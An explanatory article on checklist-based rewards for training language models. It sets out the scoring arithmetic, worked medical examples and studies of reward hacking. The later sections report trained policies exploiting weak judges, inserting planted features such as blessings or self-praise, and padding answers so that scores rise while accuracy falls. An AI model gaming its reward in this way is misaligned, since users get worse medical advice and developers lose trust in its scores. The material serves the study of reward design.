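# Checklist rewards: how trained models exploit equally weighted pass/fail criteria

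## How a list of pass/fail criteria becomes a training reward

A checklist reward is a score for a language model's answer, calculated from a list of requirements that the answer either meets or fails. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, a program grades them, and developers adjust the model to write more answers like those with higher grades. Since 2025 the method has spread to tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice or following instructions with several conditions.

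The model being trained is called the policy. It samples each answer from a probability distribution, so it will usually give two different answers to the same prompt if asked twice. A criterion is one pass/fail requirement, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". The criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, form its checklist ("rubric" in most of the literature). A judge, usually a second language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and an aggregation rule combines those verdicts into one number, the reward.

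### One question, seven criteria, four answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the company Scale AI, reproduce a checklist from their medical training data. The question concerns a 50-year-old man of 65 kg with dangerously acidic blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer, which stands in for an expert's, recommends only about 150, because a rapid full correction can itself do harm. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote seven criteria from the question and the reference answer. In shortened form, with the weights that the researchers attach to each label when they add verdicts up, they are:

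| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why only a partial correction is safe | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before giving the adjusted dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
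| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Warns about correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The policy now answers the question several times. Gunjal and colleagues draw sixteen answers per prompt, but four invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. Answer A meets every criterion except remarking on the base deficit. Answer B applies the formula, cites the patient's figures, notes the severe acidosis and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer C recommends 150 mEq and gives the reason and the warning, but shows no calculation and ignores the patient's figures. Answer D describes the blood values as a sign of severe acidosis but never names a dose.

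For each answer the judge returns a 1 or a 0 on every criterion. With weights w and verdicts c, the reward for a checklist of k criteria is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven. If all the weights are equal, the reward is the number of criteria met divided by k. The reward is additive in either case, meaning that each criterion contributes its share whether or not the others are met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of this reward in medical training, describes the weighted sum as the most common choice in the field.

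The last step is to update the policy. Gunjal and colleagues, like most later work, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. To calculate an answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The calculations for the four answers are as follows.

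| Answer | Criteria met | Reward, equal weights | Advantage | Reward, weights above | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | +1.67 | 0.94 | +1.60 |
| B | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | −0.33 | 0.38 | −0.44 |
| C | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | −0.33 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| D | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | −1.00 | 0.19 | −1.12 |

The mean reward is 0.50 in both versions, and the standard deviation is 0.21 with equal weights and 0.28 with unequal weights. (These figures divide the sum of squared deviations by four. Software that divides by three gives smaller advantages, +1.44 instead of +1.67 for answer A. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, notes that the choice of convention affects the estimate.) With equal weights, B and C tie, although B recommends five times the safe dose. B's passes on the other criteria make up for this failure, an effect the literature calls compensation. The unequal weights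 separate the two answers by about a tenth of a point.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, so the update contains no record of which criterion earned the credit. In answer A, the sentence that gives the dose and the sentence that cites the patient's weight get the same advantage. A criterion that all the sampled answers fail has no effect on the advantages, however large its weight, because it lowers every reward equally. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

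*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages on prompts whose answers score almost the same. If three of four answers tie and the fourth passes one more criterion, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 whether that criterion carries half the total weight or a twentieth of it. Weights therefore affect which answer in a group scores highest much more than they affect the size of the update.

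### Criteria that name a fault

Many checklists include things an answer should not do. One way to count these is to subtract points when the fault occurs, as HealthBench does. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and most of the medical experiments use it as a test. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and either lay users or health professionals, each with its own physician-written criteria. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. A score below 0 is set to 0, and a score above 1 is set to 1.

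One example concerns a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The checklist gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving specific doses of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but nothing else on the list, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which is clipped to zero.

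The alternative is to give credit when the fault is absent. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add the absolute value of a negative criterion's weight to the score when the fault does not occur, and they include those weights in the denominator too. The haemophilia answer would then score 7 out of 35, or 0.20. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by rewording the criteria. Their printed checklist for the bicarbonate question has a pitfall with weight −1, "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. For the weighted sum, they rephrase pitfalls as things to do, so the table above has a warning worth 0.9.

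Mahmoud and colleagues scored one untrained model's HealthBench answers both ways and got 0.212 with subtraction and 0.474 with points awarded for avoidance, so scores from the two systems are not comparable. The difference matters less for training. Within a single prompt, one score is the other multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, and GRPO removes both the scaling and the shift when it computes advantages. This no longer holds when scores are clipped. A second haemophilia answer that met none of the positive criteria and also failed to direct the user to help would score −10 points, but after clipping it would tie with the answer at −3, so the policy could learn nothing from the difference between them.

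### One verdict per criterion, or one for the whole list

Everything so far assumes that the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula adds them up. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. A single call to the judge can return all the verdicts, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the program then sums them. Under implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer with the entire checklist and gives one overall rating. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, this rating runs from 1 to 10, and the program rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The judge still sees the importance labels, but they have no numerical weights, so the judge decides how much to lower the rating when an answer misses an essential criterion.

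Explicit aggregation is easier to inspect, since anyone can see which criteria produced a given reward. Implicit aggregation is less transparent, but the judge may give a low score to a response that omits something essential, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Why the method spread

Reinforcement learning on language models had its clearest successes in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is the special case of their formula with one criterion of weight 1. For open-ended questions, developers had mostly relied on reward models, networks trained on human comparisons to give each answer a single score. These models tend to pick up superficial features like length and formatting, and their scores come without reasons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on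 Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, attribute much of the appeal of checklists to how people can read and change them. They trace the idea back to Constitutional AI (2022), in which written principles guide a model's feedback on answers, and to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned written safety rules directly into rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, adds that checklists also help where a correct answer exists, because checking only the final answer does not assess the reasoning behind it.

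Early results were good. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They mainly compared training on checklists with the same training on a bare 1-to-10 rating. The best checklist variant gave a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A separate experiment, with training and test prompts both from HealthBench, gives absolute scores. Training on the bare rating gave a score of 23.9%, and letting the judge see a reference answer when rating raised it to 31.7%. Checklists that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and those it wrote from one gave 35.9%. Human-written checklists gave about the same, 34.8%. So the checklist and the reference answer each improved the score. Using the same four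 generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a checklist for each prompt.

Checklists also made small judges more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, training with the checklist reached 26.7%, against 22.0% for the rating alone. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded responses both during training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so the policy may have learned what that judge tends to reward as well as better medicine. The multiple-choice gain doesn't have this problem, but it is smaller than the HealthBench gain.

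Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used checklists to train models to follow instructions in general. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, looked at answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 user instructions and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, giving each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The scoring is not strictly pass/fail, because the judge gave each item 25 scores between 0 and 100, which were then averaged. Small programs handled items that code can check exactly, such as the number of commas. The policy was trained with direct preference optimisation rather than GRPO. They computed the weighted average score for two answers to each prompt, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion, and trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

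| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FollowBench, all conditions met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test models on requests with several conditions, and Arena-Hard compares general answers with those of GPT-4. Of the training signals tested, only the checklist improved on the starting model on all five benchmarks. But the reward model scored higher than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much higher on AlpacaEval, another general test (44.8 against 36.2). When the starting model had no instruction training, imitating existing conversations worked better than the checklist on FollowBench. In early runs, some policies wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers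 added a requirement to address the request directly to every checklist, at the maximum weight.

Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation performed better overall than explicit aggregation, and they called fixed weighted sums potentially brittle, although both methods beat the untrained model. Importance labels made little difference in their tests. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, using a medical model with 31 billion parameters. Its developers trained the same model with each method for 200 steps and tested it on HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 conversations that were most difficult for models, and on HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 conversations written by physicians.

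| Aggregation | Hard | Professional | Hard, adjusted for length | Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 56.19 | 68.30 | 3.82 | 44.57 |
| Implicit | 50.50 | 64.07 | 31.94 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation scores higher than implicit aggregation on the plain score but lower once the score penalises length, with a very large gap on the Hard set. Its answers grew to about twice the length, and they met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for implicit aggregation. The developers suggest that a judge's overall rating eventually stops rising as an answer adds more material, whereas a sum increases with each additional criterion met. They chose implicit aggregation. Most of their configurations had only one training run, but a gap of 28 points is hard to attribute to chance.

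### Reward hacking

A checklist score stands in for the quality its writers care about, and training can raise the score while lowering the quality, which is generally called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often by optimising the objective exactly as specified. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable with respect to the true reward if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each room. It then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although the owner would prefer the clean kitchen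 (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth 2, equal points would do no harm, because the proxy and the true reward would not rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. Even when a proxy is hackable, whether training actually moves a policy from the kitchen to the other two rooms depends on which answers it samples and how easily it can earn each point.

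## A worked example: what an average of twenty criteria pays for

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had pressure in his chest for forty minutes, that he is sweating and that his left arm aches. He thinks it is indigestion and asks which antacid to take. His symptoms are warning signs of a heart attack, so whether the answer tells him to call an ambulance matters far more than anything else on the checklist. The checklist has nineteen other criteria, and all twenty carry the same weight.

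| Concern | Criteria | Met by answer A | Met by answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an ambulance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Antacids: choice, dose, timing, interactions | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Explanation of the pain | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Habits: smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, weight | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Presentation, such as headings and tone | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Answer A scores 0.50 and answer B scores 0.75. B contains full instructions for the antacid and a good page on healthy living, but following it would leave the man at home. If these were the only two answers in the group, GRPO would give B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1, and the update would make answers like B more probable.

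An answer that met the same fifteen criteria as B and also told the man to call an ambulance would score 0.80 and beat both A and B. So compensation does damage only when the policy hardly ever samples such an answer, or when meeting the critical criterion makes some of the others harder to meet. The second condition is plausible here, since an answer that opens with an urgent instruction may well say less about antacids and diet.

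### The value of one more pass

Training adjusts the probabilities of many possible answers, so the quantity to look at is the expected reward. Let pᵢ be the probability that a sampled answer meets criterion i. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which gives

E[r] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

With twenty equal weights, the expected reward is the average of the twenty pass probabilities. Raising any one of them by 10 percentage points adds 0.10/20 = 0.005 to the expected reward, regardless of how difficult the criterion is or whether it concerns the ambulance or the headings.

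The starting pass rate affects how far a given amount of training can move each probability. Suppose that a fixed amount of training triples the odds of passing whichever criterion it works on. If half of the policy's answers have headings, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the pass probability from 50% to 75%, which adds 0.0125 to the expected reward. If only 2% of its answers mention an ambulance, the odds go from 1:49 to 3:49 and the probability to 5.8%, which adds 0.0019, less than a sixth as much.

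This arithmetic also limits the neglect of the ambulance criterion. Once 98% of answers have headings, tripling the odds of headings again adds only 1.3 points of pass probability, while tripling the odds of mentioning an ambulance adds 3.8. If the criteria did not interfere with one another, long enough training would make the model mention an ambulance more often. Sampling can delay this for a long time, though. At a pass probability of 2%, a group of sixteen answers contains no mention of an ambulance about 72% of the time, and in those groups the criterion has no effect on the advantages.

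### Break-even weights

The obvious fix is to give the ambulance criterion a larger weight, w, and leave the others at 1. Answer A then earns w + 9 points and answer B earns 15. They tie at w = 6, where both score 15/25 = 0.60, and any larger weight puts A ahead.

That figure applies to this pair of answers. In general, the break-even weight is the number of minor criteria met by the answer that omits the ambulance minus the number met by the answer that mentions it. In the worst case, the answer that mentions the ambulance meets no minor criteria and the other meets all nineteen, so the break-even weight is 19. With a weight of 20, an answer that mentions the ambulance always scores higher, because it earns at least 20 units and one that omits it earns at most 19. For single answers, this ranks the ambulance first just as lexical priority would, an ordering in which no gain on a lower objective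 can justify any loss on a higher one.

Training can still raise a policy's expected reward while making it leave the ambulance out of some answers. Suppose a policy always tells the man to call an ambulance, and training changes it so that it does so only 95% of the time but always meets two minor criteria it used to miss. It loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit and gains 2. At this weight, a policy that met all nineteen minor criteria every time but the critical one only 6% of the time would earn 19 + 1.2 = 20.2 units, slightly more than the 20 earned by a policy that always mentioned the ambulance and met no other criteria. A larger weight reduces the loss that minor passes can offset but doesn't eliminate it. At w = 1,000, two extra minor passes still make up for a drop of just under 0.2 percentage points in how often the policy mentions the ambulance, which may or may not be tolerable.

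GRPO can make the trade easier than the expected reward suggests. Suppose a group has eight short answers, which always mention the ambulance, and eight long ones, which meet two more minor criteria but omit the ambulance 5% of the time. In about 66% of such groups, no long answer omits it, so each long answer gets an advantage of +1 and each short one −1. When exactly one long answer omits it, that answer gets −3.8, and the other seven still get about +0.5 each. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the answer with the omission is almost 18 reward units below its group's mean, while a long answer in a group without omissions is only 1 above. The division reduces the ratio between these two distances from nearly 18 to less than 4.

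### Counting as a form of weighting

When criteria have equal weights, a concern's share of the reward depends on how many criteria cover it. In the invented checklist, habits account for a quarter of the total and the ambulance for a twentieth. A single paragraph on healthy living can pass all five habit criteria. If the writer had merged those five into one, A would score 10/16 and B 11/16, and the break-even weight would fall from 6 to 2. Splitting the ambulance criterion into six (call it, call it now, do not drive, and so on) would produce a tie at 15/25, provided that A met all six.

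*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with two short cases. In the first, which asks for the capital of France, an answer that names Paris scores below a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing, because two passes for style outweigh one for correctness. In the second, an answer that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours scores below a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. The cases show how equal weighting can favor the worse answer, but not how often it does. Replacing equal weights with the researchers' own importance weights raised agreement with the preferred answers by 1 to 4 percentage points across six test sets, so most of the disagreements must have had other causes.

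Looking for duplicates catches only some of this. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests removing a criterion and checking whether that changes what the checklist evaluates. If it changes only how points are allocated, the criterion is redundant. This test would probably flag three criteria that all credit one recommendation, but it would not flag the five on habits, since smoking and diet are separate subjects. A checklist with no redundant criteria can still give the most weight to whichever concern is easiest to split into parts.

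Some repetition may be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system that writes criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and then deletes only those with identical wording. It keeps similar criteria on the grounds that agreement between roles can be a sign of importance. That is reasonable if the roles arrive at those criteria independently, but if one model plays every role, the agreement may reflect little more than that model's habits.

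If the reward uses graded scores, criteria can have unequal effects even when they don't overlap. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may correctly score met criteria above unmet ones, yet leave a wider gap between the two scores on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 when headings are present and 0.1 when they are missing, but 0.6 for a clear instruction to call an ambulance and 0.4 for an unclear one. Meeting the first criterion then adds four times as much to the reward as meeting the second, although both have the same nominal weight. Strict pass/fail verdicts remove this imbalance but produce more ties.

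### When adding up is the right rule

Decision analysts used weighted sums long before anyone trained language models on them, and they worked out when a sum makes sense. In *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1976, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) start by asking the decision maker how much of one objective they would give up for a fixed improvement in another. Equal weights set the answer by default, so in the invented checklist the ambulance criterion counts exactly as much as the criterion for one heading.

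Sometimes no choice of weights can represent a person's preferences. Smith and Dyer (2021) restate the central theorem in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, citing Keeney and Raiffa's book among others. With three or more attributes, a value function that is a sum of one term for each attribute exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This means that a person's preferences about any subset of the attributes do not depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed.

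A criterion can be overwhelmingly important without violating this condition, which is why a weight of 20 was enough to rank single answers. The antacid criteria violate it because the value of giving the dose depends on the rest of the answer. When the answer also tells the man to call an ambulance, the dose is a minor extra that deals with what he asked. When it doesn't, the dose gives a man with a possible heart attack a reason to stay at home. A sum would need a positive weight for the dose in the first case and a negative one in the second. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues more generally that a flat sum treats a checklist as unordered and ignores the dependencies among its criteria.

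Standard versions of the theorem assume solvability, which means roughly that a change in one attribute can always be offset exactly by adjusting another. Gonzales notes in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* that this assumption excludes applications in which some variables are discrete. With pass/fail criteria, preferential dependence still rules out a sum, but independence no longer guarantees that suitable weights exist.

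A policy also produces its answers with certain probabilities, so choosing between policies is like choosing between gambles. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* derives the additive form for gambles from indifference between certain pairs of them. Essentially, the gambles in each pair give each attribute the same probabilities and differ only in which outcomes occur together. Suppose one policy gives both the ambulance instruction and the antacid dose in half of its answers, and neither in the other half. A second policy gives only the ambulance instruction in half of its answers and only the dose in the rest. Each criterion passes 50% of the time under both policies, so their expected rewards are identical. Anyone who thinks the dose is harmful on its own should prefer the first policy, but no additive reward can represent that preference.

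Practitioners have often accepted the approximation. Smith and Dyer mention a study for the US Air Force that added up 134 attributes to compare 43 system concepts. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, considers additive and multiplicative functions the practical choices for more than about four attributes, and thinks they may approximate preferences well even where their assumptions don't hold precisely. The multiplicative form can make passes worth more together than separately, but it can't turn a benefit into a harm, which the antacid example requires. The Air Force analysts ranked a fixed set of options, whereas training moves a policy towards whichever answers score highest, and the approximation may be worst for those answers.

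### Effort and the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked where a worker's effort goes when an employer rewards only some parts of a job. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills on the tests. Another example is piecework, where paying for volume may lower quality.

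In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks at a personal cost C, and the employer pays a rate αᵢ for each unit of measured effort on task i. The worker does best by putting effort into each task until αᵢ equals the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort. For much of the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the cost depends only on total effort, so the marginal cost is the same for every task. The worker then splits effort between two tasks only if they pay the same rate. If one pays less, the worker puts all the effort into the other.

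A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and attentive to detail. Their first proposition implies that if the job is worthless without that attention, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk. This assumes that the contractor will do some work without any incentive and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

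In the invented checklist, the judge measures the critical task, and a pass on it earns as much as a pass on any other. But rates in the model are per unit of effort, and the same amount of training earned 0.0125 on headings and 0.0019 on the ambulance, so the ambulance is in effect the poorly rewarded task. Qualities that no criterion mentions earn nothing, like the contractor's courtesy.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this lesson to reward design before checklist training spread. In its driving example, a designer can reasonably reward arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward making room for other drivers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the same theory and argues that AI is a special case because the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent. With a checklist, developers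 can see the value of every pass before training starts, but the prediction also requires knowing how much training each pass will take, which they can't read off the checklist.

The theory's account of competition between tasks carries over to a trained policy, but its assumptions about the worker do not. A policy has no distaste for effort or aversion to risk, and it does not plan how to divide its time, because training simply reinforces answers it happened to sample. Its tasks compete for the length of an answer, the capacity of the model and the number of training steps. Where none of these is a constraint, improving the headings need not make the answer less likely to tell the man to call an ambulance. Tasks can also help each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if work on one task makes another easier, rewarding the first also encourages the second. Similarly, a policy that learns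 to explain chest pain properly may get better at recognising an emergency.

Giving every answer the same reward is also a rough counterpart to the fixed wage, and it leaves the policy unchanged. This is better than using the checklist when the starting model already tells the man to call an ambulance and the checklist would train it to stop. It doesn't help a model that rarely gives that advice.

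## Medical and science answers trained against a checklist

The chest-pain checklist was invented, and the arithmetic does not show how far a real policy would follow it. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published experiments with ordinary medical and science questions that partly answer this question. They looked for two failures. In the first, the judge passes criteria that an answer does not meet, so training rewards the judge's mistakes. In the second, the judge marks every criterion correctly, but the answers still get worse because the checklist leaves out things that matter.

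The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts. The checklists came from RubricHub, a collection of criteria written by language models. Each run used one of two training judges. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a common choice because it is cheap. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, costs considerably more to run. The researchers used a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only for evaluation. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were passing criteria that the panel's majority failed.

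The four main runs pair each of two judges with each of two subjects. The researchers had the resources for only one run per combination, so chance may account for some of the differences between them.

### Passes the answer did not earn

Every 25 training steps, the current policy answered 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge passed at that point but had failed 25 steps earlier, and calculated how many of these new passes the whole panel rejected. They call the result the exploitation rate:

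exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly passed criteria)

If the training judge newly passes ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel models reject the same four, the rate is 40%. A pass that only two of the three reject does not count toward the rate, so the measure tends to be too low.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

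The panel's scores fell late in training, which is stronger evidence that the answers got worse than the rising rate is. The rate could rise just because real improvements became rarer, since a criterion that flips from fail to pass through the judge's inconsistency counts as a new pass each time. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. It rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge still produced a policy that met more criteria than the untrained model, but the later part of that training made the policy worse.

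Compared with about 3,200 human expert verdicts per subject, the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored just over 80, within the panel's range, and the weak one scored about 75. Some of the 15–21% under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved passes from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence describing what the judge had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into three main types.

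The most common error, at 36.0%, was passing an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In nine out of ten of these cases, the answer met one required condition and missed another. For example, one criterion in the collection requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge would make this error if it passed an answer that mentioned the dilution but not the comparison. Judges made this error even though the grading instructions told every judge to pass a criterion only if the answer met all of it.

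In another 34.6% of cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unsaid. For example, when a criterion asked for a recommendation and an explanation of why it was necessary, the judge passed an answer that gave only the recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right subject but did not contain what the criterion asked for. A similar error in the chest-pain case would be accepting "see a doctor if the pain persists" as an instruction to call an ambulance.

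If a judge gives full credit for one part of a two-part criterion, adding the other part earns nothing more, and training will favour whichever part is easier to produce. Splitting the criterion in two would prevent this, but under equal weights it would also double that concern's share of the reward. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

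Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They showed the policy the checklist along with the question, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the policy saw only the question. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the checklist. Within each run, the narrowing of the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

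In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine by the panel's marks when it could see the checklist, about twice the highest score the weak-judge policy reached without it. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, but it didn't know which items the checklist for a given question would contain. A policy in that position can raise its score by guessing those items better or by including more in its answer.

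*Rubric Dropout* found the same divergence between judges in newer Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results. On HealthBench Hard, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. On a science test, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. By then the science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

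GPT-4o-mini's faults were not put there deliberately, so it is hard to tell exactly what a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding known faults. Their environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to score the answer against the checklist and another to look for a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed format. The reward is the checklist score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers could see when the bonus began to drive the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to include the feature, and the checklist score stalled or fell.

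On HealthBench prompts, blessings took hold at around step 68 and self-praise only at around step 460. Features took hold sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers early in training, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs where the feature never took hold, the policy produced it too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. Training without a planted fault raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the planted words and blessings, the score reached only 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, and with self-praise it fell well below its starting point, to 36.1. Because the runs differ only in the planted fault, they provide causal evidence about particular faults, which the Scale AI runs do not, although a bonus for blessings is a much cruder fault than credit for meeting half a criterion.

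### Correct verdicts on an incomplete list

A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model's answers on 500 test prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

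The judges without the checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Rating | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
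| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The reversal is much weaker on HealthBench, where the judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model in about 57% of conversations, excluding ties. Among the four main runs, training with the strong judge lowered overall quality less than training with the weak one, by 0.95 instead of 2.26 points in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

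The judges without a checklist were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a response listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are reasonable in medicine, but they put the kind of answer that the training produced at a disadvantage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in medicine with two other model judges. One preferred the untrained model in about two pairs out of three, and the other in nearly all. The two disagreed about science, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. The reversal is therefore best established for medicine, and so far the evidence for it comes from model judges.

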